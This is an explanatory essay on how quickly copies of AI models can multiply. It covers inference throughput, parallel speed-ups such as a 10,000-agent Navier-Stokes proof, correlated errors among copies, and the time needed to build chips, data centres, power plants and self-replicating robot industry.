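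the larger of 869 + 0.5B and 1.5B

Reading the weights 1,000 times takes 869 milliseconds, however many copies are running. Each copy adds half a millisecond for reading its own context and 1.5 milliseconds for arithmetic. The chips can read and calculate at the same time, so the total time is the longer of the reading time and the arithmetic time.

By this formula, a single copy would write 1,150 tokens a second. With 869 copies, each would write about 770 a second, but the rack would produce 580 times as much as with one. Adding more copies beyond that would slow each one down without raising the rack's total output. With 5,000 copies, each would write about 130 tokens a second.

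When Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs, it found that real racks are slower, with a delay of about five milliseconds for each step of generation. Many operators reduce the effect of such delays with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them at once. If the guesses are right, the main model can produce several tokens in a single step. After allowing for real-world inefficiencies, Epoch AI estimated the rack's total output at about 400,000 tokens a second.

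### Dividing one job among many copies

Amdahl's law, which Sotala applied to processors, also limits how quickly copies can finish one job together. If 95% of the work can be split among them, 10,000 copies finish only about 20 times as fast as one.

Suppose a job would take a single copy 100 days, and five days of that work has to happen in sequence. A hundred copies could divide the remaining 95 days' work among them and finish the whole job in just under six days. Ten thousand copies would do the divided work in about 14 minutes, but the job would still take just over five days, so the additional 9,900 copies would save less than a day.

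Making each copy twice as fast would also halve the time for the sequential work, so the 10,000 copies would finish in two and a half days. An operator with one urgent job may therefore do better with a few hundred fast copies than with thousands of slow ones. For 10,000 unrelated jobs, more copies are usually better, since no job has to wait for another.

The speedup depends heavily on how much of the work the copies can divide among themselves. If they could divide 99.9% of it, Amdahl's law implies that 10,000 copies would be about 900 times as fast as one. This estimate leaves out the time the copies spend explaining their results to one another and combining them, which can grow as the team gets larger.

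### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, is one example. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at the same time and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs, and verifying it.

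If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, or about a century. Together they wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of 41 tokens per second per agent. That speed is normal for commercial services, so the quick result came from the number of agents and the model's ability, not from unusually fast copies.

A single agent writing at that speed would need a century to write as much. But a lone agent might not have needed to write all of it, so the 10,000 agents may have been less than 10,000 times as fast as one. OpenAI encouraged groups to try different approaches, and asked some for a proof that the flow stays smooth and others for a proof that it can break down, so much of the work probably contributed nothing to the final proof. If the 20-fold speed-up in the 95% example applied here, one agent would have needed about 73 days. Nobody has published a run with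 a single agent, so the true speed-up is unknown.

Parts of the project had to happen in order. OpenAI had also asked agents to solve a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other Millennium Prize Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. If the Euler agents were among the first to start, the Navier–Stokes proof came less than 40 hours after the Euler one. Assigning more agents to Navier–Stokes on the first day would not have given them the Euler solution sooner unless the Euler group had also worked faster. The translation into Lean couldn't finish until the proof was complete.

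The agents spent relatively little of their effort communicating. They sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each, one every 20 minutes. They wrote an average of 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. From time to time, OpenAI also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents could therefore explore separately for long periods and still benefit from one another's progress.

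OpenAI executives put the project's cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If it cost three million dollars, that would be $300 per agent, or about $23 per million tokens the agents wrote. Starting thousands of copies takes little time, but few problems are worth millions of dollars to solve a few weeks sooner.

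The 88 hours also leave out earlier work by people. The agents drew on decades of mathematics, and OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. Even a rumour that a problem has a solution can help a company decide where to use thousands of agents. OpenAI later learned that the rumours were about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their unpublished work, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

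### When copies make the same mistakes

The opinions of ten thousand copies of a model are not independent. Suppose that 101 advisers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 98% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60% of the time, the same as a single adviser, if they always make the same mistakes.

Copies of a model are only partly independent of one another. The software usually chooses tokens partly at random, so two copies can take different approaches to the same question. They also differ in what they have read during their tasks. But if training has left a false belief in the weights, every copy starts with it, and a copy checking another's work may miss the same error.

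OpenAI gave different groups of agents different instructions, which made it less likely that all the agents would pursue the same bad idea. Lean was an even better safeguard because it applies fixed logical rules, so it would have rejected a proof with a gap even if every agent had missed the gap. People still have to make sure that the statement Lean checked is the one they wanted to prove.

Most work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. A company that uses copies to write a business plan can ask more copies to review it, but it may learn more from another developer's model or from a person who knows the market. These reviewers may be slower, and the other model may share some of the copies' errors because it learned from similar text.

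Shared errors can also affect many customers at once. An accountant who misunderstands a tax rule harms only their own clients, but a widely used model that makes the same mistake could lead thousands of firms to file incorrect returns in the same week. The developer can also correct the model for all of them at once. Noticing the error and training a better version may take weeks, but replacing the weights on thousands of chips can take as little as 20 seconds.

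## Building the chips and data centres that copies need

Loading a model onto chips that an operator already has takes seconds or minutes. When all those chips are busy, more copies need more hardware, and the wait depends on how many copies the operator wants. Renting a few more chips may take hours or days. Making a billion copies, as Hanson suggested doing with one good lawyer, would require new factories and power plants.

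In tests, Quilici and colleagues ran 48 coding agents per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 chip costs roughly $40,000, so at that density each agent needs about $830 worth of chip, far less than it costs to raise a child. But a billion agents would need about 21 million chips, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship only 5.9 million in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 such chips uses more than 100 kilowatts. A billion agents would therefore use at least 29 gigawatts, or about 5% of the electricity that the United States generates.

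In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait for computing power at different levels of investment:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
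| Have an existing chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the wait. Epoch AI predicted that the longer waits would slow growth, because investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. If the value of OpenAI's computing hardware kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach a trillion dollars in about 2030, but the longer waits would delay that until about 2035.

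The leading developers have not yet slowed their spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling.

### Making a chip

Companies publish little about how long it takes to design an AI chip. Agent Community's *The Harness Eats the Model* (2026) gives a timeline of 16 months for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house chip, and calls it stunning, so most designs presumably take longer. A company can release better chips more often than the time one design takes would suggest, because it can work on several generations at once. Nvidia's H100 began shipping in 2022 and its Rubin chips in 2026, with the Blackwell generation in between. The next generation, Feynman, should follow in 2028.

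Once a design is ready, a factory prints it on wafers, thin discs of silicon. This takes hundreds of steps and typically three to five months for an advanced chip. Machines then cut each wafer into rectangles called dies. A single speck of dust can ruin a die, so larger dies are more likely to fail:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shrank its logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic, from about 6.65 cm² to about 4 cm² between its 2025 and 2026 models. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this to get more working dies from each wafer. With one defect per 5 cm², for example, 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones.

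A logic die needs memory to supply it with data. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies. In a step called packaging, they place the HBM beside the logic dies on another piece of silicon that carries thousands of fine wires. A Blackwell chip has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Packaging and testing usually take several more weeks.

Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than logic dies, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Extra logic dies would have sat in storage until there was enough memory and packaging capacity to finish them. A company that orders tens of thousands of chips therefore waits longer than manufacturing alone takes if other customers have already reserved the scarce memory and packaging capacity.

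### Building a chip factory

A chip maker can upgrade an existing factory in about two years. The equipment, much of it from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Engineers then install it and find out why many of the first chips don't work.

A new chip factory takes longer. American ones took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, expected to need about three years in Arizona. Permits can add several years, although Epoch AI thinks the current US government is less likely to let them delay a project. Epoch estimates that construction and the work beforehand take four to five years in total.

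The supply of AI chips has grown much faster than these times seem to allow. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) explains that before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Chip factories can easily switch designs, so they could make more AI chips by making fewer other chips. Once AI chips take up most of the suitable capacity, further growth depends on new factories and better designs.

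A chip factory that takes four and a half years to build is hard to plan when demand doubles every nine months, because demand would be 64 times as high by the time the factory was finished. Better chip designs would supply part of the increase, so factories wouldn't have to produce 64 times as many chips. But the owner would still have to commit billions of dollars years before most of the customers existed.

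### Building a data centre and powering it

Data centres take less time to build. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days after reportedly being told it would take two years. Epoch AI tracked some of the largest American projects and found that companies plan to reach one gigawatt, about the average electricity use of Seattle, within one to two years of starting construction. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is typical. It will cost $32 billion, needs a few thousand construction workers and should take about two years. Meta's Hyperion is slower. According to Epoch AI's 2025 article, it is due to be finished in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began, with a capacity of more than 1.5 gigawatts.

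Epoch AI counts construction time from when satellite images or permits show that work has begun on the land. The figure of one to two years excludes the time a company spends finding a site and arranging its electricity supply. It also depends partly on companies' plans, which can be delayed. For less well-documented buildings, Epoch AI assumes that operation starts 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment isn't ready.

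Builders save time by opening a site in stages, running chips in the first building while they work on the next. As a result, the largest sites have grown very quickly. According to Epoch AI, the biggest AI data centre in August 2024 was Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, with the computing power of 80,000 H100 chips. By June 2025, the biggest was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with the computing power of 300,000 H100s. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months, but the record for electrical power has doubled only every ten, because newer chips do more work per watt.

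American power plants of 100 to 1,000 megawatts have historically taken two to six years to build. Developers can avoid some of the delay by generating their own electricity. Stargate Abilene will start with on-site gas generators and connect to the grid later for more power.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that makers of generators and transformers would also need new factories to keep up with much faster construction of data centres. At normal profit margins, those factories are worth building only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. A manufacturer that doubts the AI boom will last that long has good reason not to expand, even if its customers are willing to wait years for a turbine.

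### How fast computing capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold, doubling about every four and a half months. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

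When sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total amount of computing power grows at the same rate. If this year's sales are S and sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the total ever sold is

S × (1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + …) = S ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67S

If the total AI computing power ever sold doubles every nine months, about 60% of it would be less than a year old. The measured totals fit this reasonably well. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The most recent doubling of the human population took 48 years, 64 times as long as nine months.

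The growth comes from making more chips and better ones. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip must have been about 20% more powerful than in the previous quarter.

Capacity to run agents grew even faster, rising 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The figure of 2.6 covers only arithmetic, while Epoch AI's measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and how quickly chips can exchange data. Memory usually limits how many agents with long contexts a chip can run, so better memory raises capacity even if arithmetic gets no faster.

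Suppose an old chip has enough arithmetic capacity for 100 agents but only enough memory for ten. A new chip with twice the arithmetic capacity and four times the memory can run 40 agents, so the number of agents quadruples although arithmetic capacity only doubles. But once a chip has enough memory to keep its arithmetic units busy, adding more memory doesn't let it run more agents of the same kind.

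### Twenty-four doublings

If computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would double 24 times in the 18 years a newborn takes to grow up. Total capacity would then be nearly 17 million (2²⁴) times as large as when the child was born.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents after 2025's sales. Seventeen million times that capacity would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents for every person now alive. The 2025 chips would use more than ten gigawatts, even before cooling. Without better efficiency, 17 million times as much computing would need about as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun.

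*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a study of more than 500 large AI systems, found that performance per watt rises about 1.34-fold a year. If that continued, electricity use would grow 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Even so, by the time the child was about nine, AI chips would need as much electricity as the world generates now.

Money would run short earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026. Computing per dollar improves about 1.35-fold a year, so spending would have to grow almost 1.9-fold a year to maintain the trend. It would pass 10% of today's US output in about three years and 100% in about seven. Investors might spend a large share of output if AI made the economy much bigger, but they would have to invest much of the money before they knew whether it would.

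In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. From that point, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding at the same rate. However, an Epoch AI analysis in August concluded from Anthropic's experience that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

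Chip supply is the more urgent limit. A factory that a chip maker starts planning now would open in about 2031, when the trend would require around 50 times today's capacity. Until then, chip makers have to rely on upgrades, better designs and the factories already under construction. Limits on chip production and money would therefore probably end the nine-month doubling well before the world ran out of electricity, although local power shortages could delay individual sites. Factories run by robots might later shorten some of these waits.

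Even if the trend lasted only three more years, computing capacity would grow to 16 times its current level before the newborn started school.

### More demand than supply

An operator can use extra chips to run new copies only if existing users don't need those chips first. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Google was processing about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier, and an estimate for all providers combined showed similar growth. The world's capacity to generate tokens with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year.

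Epoch AI looked at heavy users to see how close demand was to supply. Apple reportedly allowed some software engineers to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's employees were each using the equivalent of about one million a day. If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

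The world's Blackwell chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, which was at least five times this demand. If demand keeps growing tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand will close a fivefold gap in about 18 months. For the longest contexts, the highest estimate of demand was already eight times the supply.

Both growth rates are uncertain, and they don't measure quite the same thing. Much of the rise in tokens may come from small models, which need less computing per token. Better methods also let a small model do work that used to need a large one. Blackwell chips make up only about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the total supply was larger than these figures suggest. Epoch AI expected a shortage mainly of the most capable models and of capacity for long tasks. It expected prices for both to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models.

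By May, Anthropic had lowered its customers' usage limits at busy times. In October, Epoch AI reported that the work coding agents did for OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. In November, demand for chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Starting a copy is just as quick during a chip shortage, but the operator has to stop another copy or outbid somebody else for the chips. The cost of one more copy then depends on how much money other uses of the chips could bring in, which may be far more than the cost of the electricity.

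### Plenty of energy but too few chips

China has less trouble than most countries with electricity. According to SemiAnalysis, China has added generating capacity since 2011 equal to that of the entire US grid. But it can't make or buy enough advanced chips. Since 2022, only about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China, including chips it makes itself, compared with 72% to the United States.

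Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows the effect of this shortage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) traces its construction through satellite images. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. Two more had opened by August 2026. They gave Horinger computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment, at an estimated cost of $6.4 billion.

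That is 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per watt. Better chips therefore explain some of the 14-fold difference, but most of it comes from Colossus 2 having far more power and equipment.

Horinger seems to have spare power. According to Xataka, its electrical substation has a capacity of 304 megawatts, while the computing equipment used 170 megawatts in August. Reported figures also suggest that companies had filled only about 76% of the server racks in the surrounding district. Neither figure proves that there was a chip shortage, because a growing site will naturally have spare capacity.

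Huawei's total production is stronger evidence. Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million H100s, about 26 times as much. The Council on Foreign Relations also puts Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei sent every chip it made this year to Horinger, the site would still have less computing power than Colossus 2.

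The shortage is mainly of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's own HBM could support only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Huawei is getting around this partly by using slower memory and partly by using up foreign HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by then, but Huawei's chips would still be far less powerful than Nvidia's. US export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, and Chinese manufacturers are unlikely to have equivalents before 2030.

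Other Chinese companies also depend on this supply. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger site in Inner Mongolia, possibly for TikTok's owner ByteDance, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips. TechNode (2026) reports that the AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best chips, the Ascend 950DT, at another site in the region. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so supplying DeepSeek would take the entire output for about six months. DeepSeek wants the chips to run its models rather than train them. It can copy a finished model to the new site in minutes or hours, but when the copies can start work depends on how many chips Huawei can produce.

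## Robots and factories that build more of themselves

A copy of a model can start work in seconds, but people still have to build the chips, data centres and power plants that it needs. If machines could do this work, the supply of hardware would no longer depend on the number of human workers. The number of machines could then grow as fast as factories could build more factories.

### Von Neumann's machine

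In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself from loose parts around it. His imagined machine has a constructor that builds whatever a set of instructions describes, a copier that duplicates instructions, and a controller that operates the other two. If the instructions describe all three components, the constructor can assemble a second machine. The copier then duplicates the instructions, and the controller puts the duplicate inside the new machine, which can repeat the process.

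Von Neumann's machine needs only one plan, because the constructor follows it and the copier duplicates it without following it. This solves the apparent paradox that a machine containing a complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Biologists later found that living cells also both follow the instructions in their DNA and copy it.

Von Neumann's machine finds its parts ready-made, but a real robot's motors, chips and steel have to be made first. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots around the clock in a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). Those robots don't mine the ore or make the chips. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar think individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves, but a network of factories could do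 so collectively, with each factory making parts for machines that other factories use.

### How many robots there are

About five million industrial robots were working in factories in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, so they must also have retired roughly 200,000. According to Forethought, the number of robots most recently doubled in six years. At 9% a year, the next doubling would take about eight. The number of robots is growing much faster than the human population but much more slowly than AI computing power.

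Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a few movements. Output of other types is growing faster, as Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found when they estimated production for Epoch AI:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
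| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend for humanoids, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output has kept rising in 2026, but estimates differ by a factor of two. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide counts, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's count of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments at over 40,000, or 97% of the world total (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Even the lowest of these six-month figures is higher than Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025.

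The Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT (2026) took nearly two years to make its first 1,000 humanoids, about another year to reach 5,000 and another three months to reach 10,000. Some now work on production lines. At a car-parts company, they complete an assembly task in as little as 13 seconds and succeed more than 99% of the time. That is impressive for a humanoid, but at that speed a 1% failure rate would mean almost three failures an hour.

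### If everyone wanted a robot

Denain and Rivière also asked how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. With unlimited money, a company could build a robot factory in six to nine months in China. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, although converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

Most robot components would be easy to get. The main exception is precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. One type of reducer is the planetary gearbox. A fairly simple humanoid needs six of them, and the world makes about three million a year. If nobody else bought any, that would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Manufacturers can expand reducer production more easily than chip production because reducers need less precision and no clean rooms.

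Past emergencies give some idea of the possible pace. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster, but the United States still took four years to build the industry from almost nothing.

Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, if demand jumped at the end of 2027. A robot that never stopped would work about as many hours as four people, so ten million robots could do the work of about 40 million people. By comparison, more than 100 million people turn 20 every year. The production estimates assume that people run the factories without any help from the robots.

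### The Von Neumann growth rate

Von Neumann also worked on the economics of growth. The fastest rate at which an economy can grow if all its output goes into making more productive equipment is known as the Von Neumann growth rate. It's easiest to calculate for an imaginary economy with one industry, which makes machines using other machines. Three numbers describe the industry:

- a is the share of its output that it uses up as inputs, such as materials and energy
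- k is the value of the equipment it needs for each unit of yearly output
- d is the share of its equipment that wears out each year

Equipment worth K produces K/k a year. The industry uses up a share a of this, which leaves (1 − a)K/k. It has to spend dK on replacing worn-out equipment and can add the rest to its stock. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

growth = (1 − a)/k − d

Suppose a is 0.5, k is 0.6 and d is 0.08. The growth rate is then 0.5/0.6 − 0.08 = 0.753 per year, and the economy doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.753 = 0.92 years, or about 11 months. If the industry needed twice as much equipment for the same output, doubling would take just over two years. Wear matters much less, since equipment that lasted forever would shorten the doubling time by only about a month.

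The formula leaves out workers. A new machine is of little use if nobody is free to operate it, and the number of people grows slowly. Binder (2026) therefore argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that today's growth rates are a poor guide to an economy that can manufacture its own workers. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the remainder replaces old equipment.

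### A fully automated economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated the Von Neumann growth rate for a fully automated version of the American economy. He used government tables for 2017 that record what each industry buys from the others, and divided the economy into 398 industries. The calculation has the form

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

where x lists the output of every industry. A contains the inputs that each industry uses up, D the equipment it has to replace and K the equipment it needs. The calculation finds the mix of industries that gives the highest growth rate, g. With a single industry, it reduces to the formula above.

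Binder assumes that robots and computers replace every worker, that a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, and that industries otherwise keep their 2017 methods. Binder uses Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain as the computing needed to replace a worker, which implies that a server with eight AI chips could replace about 130 workers.

If a worker costs $30 an hour, such a robot pays for itself in six weeks. The economy can't double that quickly, because robots also need steel, electricity and factories, which take longer to reproduce. For the same reason, the price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy doubles. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in just over two years with factories running their current hours.

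Construction delays matter more. If equipment takes T years to come into use, the equipment that arrives today comes from the smaller output of T years ago. For an economy with one industry, the formula becomes

g = (1 − a)/k × e^(−gT) − d

In the example above, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 15, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 24. Even if all equipment took four and a half years to build, about as long as a new chip factory, the economy would double in about three years. Doubling can take less time than construction because companies can start more factories each year without waiting for the earlier ones to open.

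Binder assumed an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. A building's average delay is only about half its construction time, since the builder uses some of the materials near the end. He also doubled the equipment that mining needs, to allow for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. These are his doubling times:

| How hard factories work | All output reinvested | People consume part of it |
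|---|---|---|
| The most they could sustain in a national emergency | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Every hour of the week | 9 months | 1.2 years |

Robots would still have to stop machines for repairs, so Binder expects a result between the two rows. The right-hand column uses a standard economic model of how much people save when investment pays well. Binder found similar growth rates for other rich countries, so the result isn't specific to the United States.

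The tables are good evidence of how much equipment and material industries use today, but the calculation also assumes that robots could do every job in those industries, which the tables can't show.

### Getting there from today's economy

The American economy has plenty of shops, offices and homes but makes relatively few of the machines that make other machines, so it would have to change a great deal before it could grow at its maximum rate. Binder modelled this change across 71 industries and used energy production as a measure of the economy's size, because everything else depends on it. In his model, electricity generation would double about four years after full automation became possible, then double again in another two. The number of robots would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

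In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13% a year, and in about 12 years if they invest only 0.1%. The share makes relatively little difference because the automated sector soon produces most of its own equipment. Demolishing shops and offices to reuse their materials would save a few months at most.

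### Faster methods

Companies designed today's factories around expensive workers and machines that last for decades. In a fast-growing robot economy, it would make sense to use more labour and cheaper, less durable equipment. Halving k in the one-industry example would cut the doubling time from 11 months to less than six, even if the equipment wore out two and a half times as fast.

Some older methods could be the better choice once labour is almost free. A steel mill from 1947, for example, needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne of steel. Companies could also do without offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Binder estimates that changes like these would allow output to double every four to eight months with existing or past technology. He is most confident about removing things that only human workers need. The gains from flimsier equipment are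 more speculative, because engineers would have to work out how far they could simplify each machine.

### Energy

Energy is the tightest limit on growth in Binder's calculations. Burning much more coal and gas would badly damage the climate, and cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Solar power is an alternative, but it requires a lot of equipment. With current technology, a solar electricity industry takes about 1.6 years to generate the energy needed to double its capacity. Its growth rate can't exceed one divided by this payback time, so electricity supply would take at least about 13 months to double, however quickly other industries grew. Binder estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

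Better technology could change this greatly. Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive outdoors for decades. Binder describes a panel made of thin plastic film that lasts only a year, together with cheap iron batteries. The system, including 1,000 kilometres of power lines, would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. After allowing for factories and transport, he calculates that the energy supply could double in ten days to a month.

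That figure is the fastest that energy would allow, and Binder doesn't present it as a forecast for the economy. The design depends on perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers don't yet use in this form on a large scale. One part of the battery has to last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. Robots and chips also have longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder thinks they could hold growth back more than energy does.

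### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar at Forethought use rougher calculations than Binder but consider a longer period, which they divide into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then controls factories that robots run without people, and eventually uses nanotechnology, machines small enough to build things almost atom by atom.

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise them as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again, for a roughly tenfold increase in total. The estimate for firms seems high. It assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best, but some of the best firms have advantages such as a good location or the power to charge high prices.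 Binder treats only about a third of the productivity gap between factories as closable through better management and technology.

For the second stage, they estimate how quickly robots could double in number with today's physical technology. American manufacturers have equipment and buildings worth about twice the value they add each year, which suggests a doubling time of about two years, or less with good AI management. A second method starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year, and so would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheaper AI labour might lower it to about one year. They settle on about a year, although their appendix ends with the less confident "a few years".

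Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from experience in other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots. If the first three doublings took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. After a little over five years, there would be 512 times as many robots. All later doublings, however many, would fit into the following nine months, so some physical limit would have to end the acceleration, as with Yudkowsky's ever-faster computers.

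Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for that limit. They suggest that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. However, flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, much as von Neumann's machine finds its parts lying around. Robots would need a whole economy to supply them with metal, chips and power. The examples show that complex things can reproduce quickly when well supplied, which is weak evidence about how fast an entire industrial system can grow. Binder's estimate for solar power is more relevant, but it covers only energy.

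### Could chips hold everything back?

Robots need chips to control them, and advanced chips are among the hardest things to make. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States, describes a scenario in which AI does all office work at ten times human speed. With capable humanoid robots as well, the engineer expects capacity for advanced chips to grow by 17% to 18% a year over the next two to three years, compared with 14% otherwise. At those rates, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

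The engineer argues mainly that faster thinking can't remove the need to wait for physical results. A small change at one step of manufacturing may cause a defect hundreds of steps later, and engineers have to process real wafers to find it. Some faults appear only in mass production. Even the concrete for a new factory takes about a month to reach full strength. Humanoid robots would add little because machines already do nearly all the work in an advanced chip factory apart from maintenance and repairs. The engineer admits that the 20% to 30% improvement in the growth rate is a guess.

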